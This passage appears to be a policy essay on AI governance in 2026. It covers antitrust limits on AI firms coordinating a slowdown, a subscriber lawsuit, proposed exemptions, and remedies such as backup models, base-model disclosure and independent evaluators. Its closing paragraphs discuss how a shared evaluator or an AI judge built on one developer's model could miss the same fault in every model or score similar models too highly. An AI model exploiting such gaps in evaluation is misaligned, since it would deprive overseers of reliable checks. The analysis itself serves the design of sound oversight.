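The disagreement is mostly about the last row. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 policy covered technical information about threats and doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the article appeared, which left companies with less guidance than before.

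Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the essay appeared, claiming that a collective slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their central claim, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

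The plaintiffs have a precedent from 1978, when the US Supreme Court struck down a rule against engineers competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that danger from competition itself was no defence. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists. Public statements of support are weak evidence of one, and each company had its own reasons to be careful after July.

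Some lawyers think a slowdown could be legal. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have proposed joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. But cooperation on safety technology can turn into an agreement to do no more than the minimum. The same article notes that car makers in Europe paid fines of about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

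Officials reacted coolly to the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted protection from new competitors. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former officials from Democratic administrations, were also sceptical, according to Mondaq, so the doubts were not confined to one party. The Justice Department invited the companies to submit specific proposals. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

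It isn't clear how broad an antitrust exemption the companies were asking for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an attempt to put one into law. A waiver for conversations is much easier to justify than permission to limit output, because conversations can be useful even if each company then decides for itself.

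Critics also question Anthropic's motives for requesting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But sincere concern and self-interest can both lead a company to ask for a slowdown, so neither suspicion shows that the proposed slowdown would be bad for safety.

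Open-weight models are only a few months behind those of the leading American companies. If these companies paused for a long time while open-weight developers kept their pace, the pause would mostly change who leads. Developers that train their models on the leaders' outputs would slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters assessing a specific plan in advance. The Chamber is a business lobby and the experts are anonymous, but their answer resembles what current and former officials had said. Such guidance would let companies share test results and warnings with little legal risk, but it would not settle whether they may agree to limit how fast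 they develop AI.

A law could impose a limit directly, since companies wouldn't need to agree on it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved in this direction by proposing principles for legislation. The list in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) includes a speed limit meant to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Legislation would bind companies that refuse to cooperate, and elected politicians would answer for it. But it takes longer, and large companies will still try to shape the rules in their favour.

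### Backups, disclosure and outside evaluators

Other remedies are less ambitious and don't require rivals to agree on anything. Each works against some kinds of sharing and leaves others untouched.

| Remedy | Same architecture | Same weights | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup model | Only if its design differs | Only if its base differs | Only if another company runs it |
| Disclosure of a model's base | No | Yes | Partly |
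| Independent evaluators | Partly | Partly | Yes |

A backup is most useful against outages, provided that the customer tests it regularly and knows which suppliers it shares with the main system. A backup from a different brand can still share the main model's faults. For example, a company that uses Kimi K3 and keeps Fireworks' version in reserve has two suppliers, but both versions come from the same original weights, so the reserve offers little protection against a hidden fault in K3. A backup with a different architecture may add some protection, but without controlled comparisons it is impossible to say whether it justifies the cost.

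Customers can avoid buying products built on the same base model only if they know which model each one uses. Many developers of open-weight models name theirs voluntarily. Sellers of closed products may not, and Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 make nearly identical errors, which shows how buyers could miss a close link. A disclosure rule could require sellers to name the base model, its version and any other model whose outputs they used in training. This would cost little, and when someone found a fault in a model, users of models derived from it would know that theirs might share it. The rule wouldn't reveal that two companies had trained on the same web pages, and a developer that had copied a rival's outputs without permission would have a reason to lie.

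Independent evaluators are meant to check the power of a single developer. Holland & Knight describe Amodei's proposal to give outside experts, such as the research organisation METR, lasting, employee-like access to a company's systems. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to use evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could then ask a federal judge to block the model, but only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could report a lesser problem but couldn't stop the release. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) mention a competing bill that would add audits of AI that helps to build new models.

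Access is useful only if evaluators are free to report what they find. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, claims that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work. It also claims that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has a funder with personal ties to Anthropic. Whether or not these claims are true, a company that chooses and pays its own examiner can replace a strict one. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and collect the fees from all developers.

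A shared evaluator could also create a common weakness. If one organisation examined all five developers' models with the same tests, a gap in those tests would let the same fault go undetected in all of them. If it used an AI judge built on one developer's model, that judge might score models like itself too highly. Two evaluators with separate tests and judges built on different developers' models would cost more but be less likely to miss the same fault.
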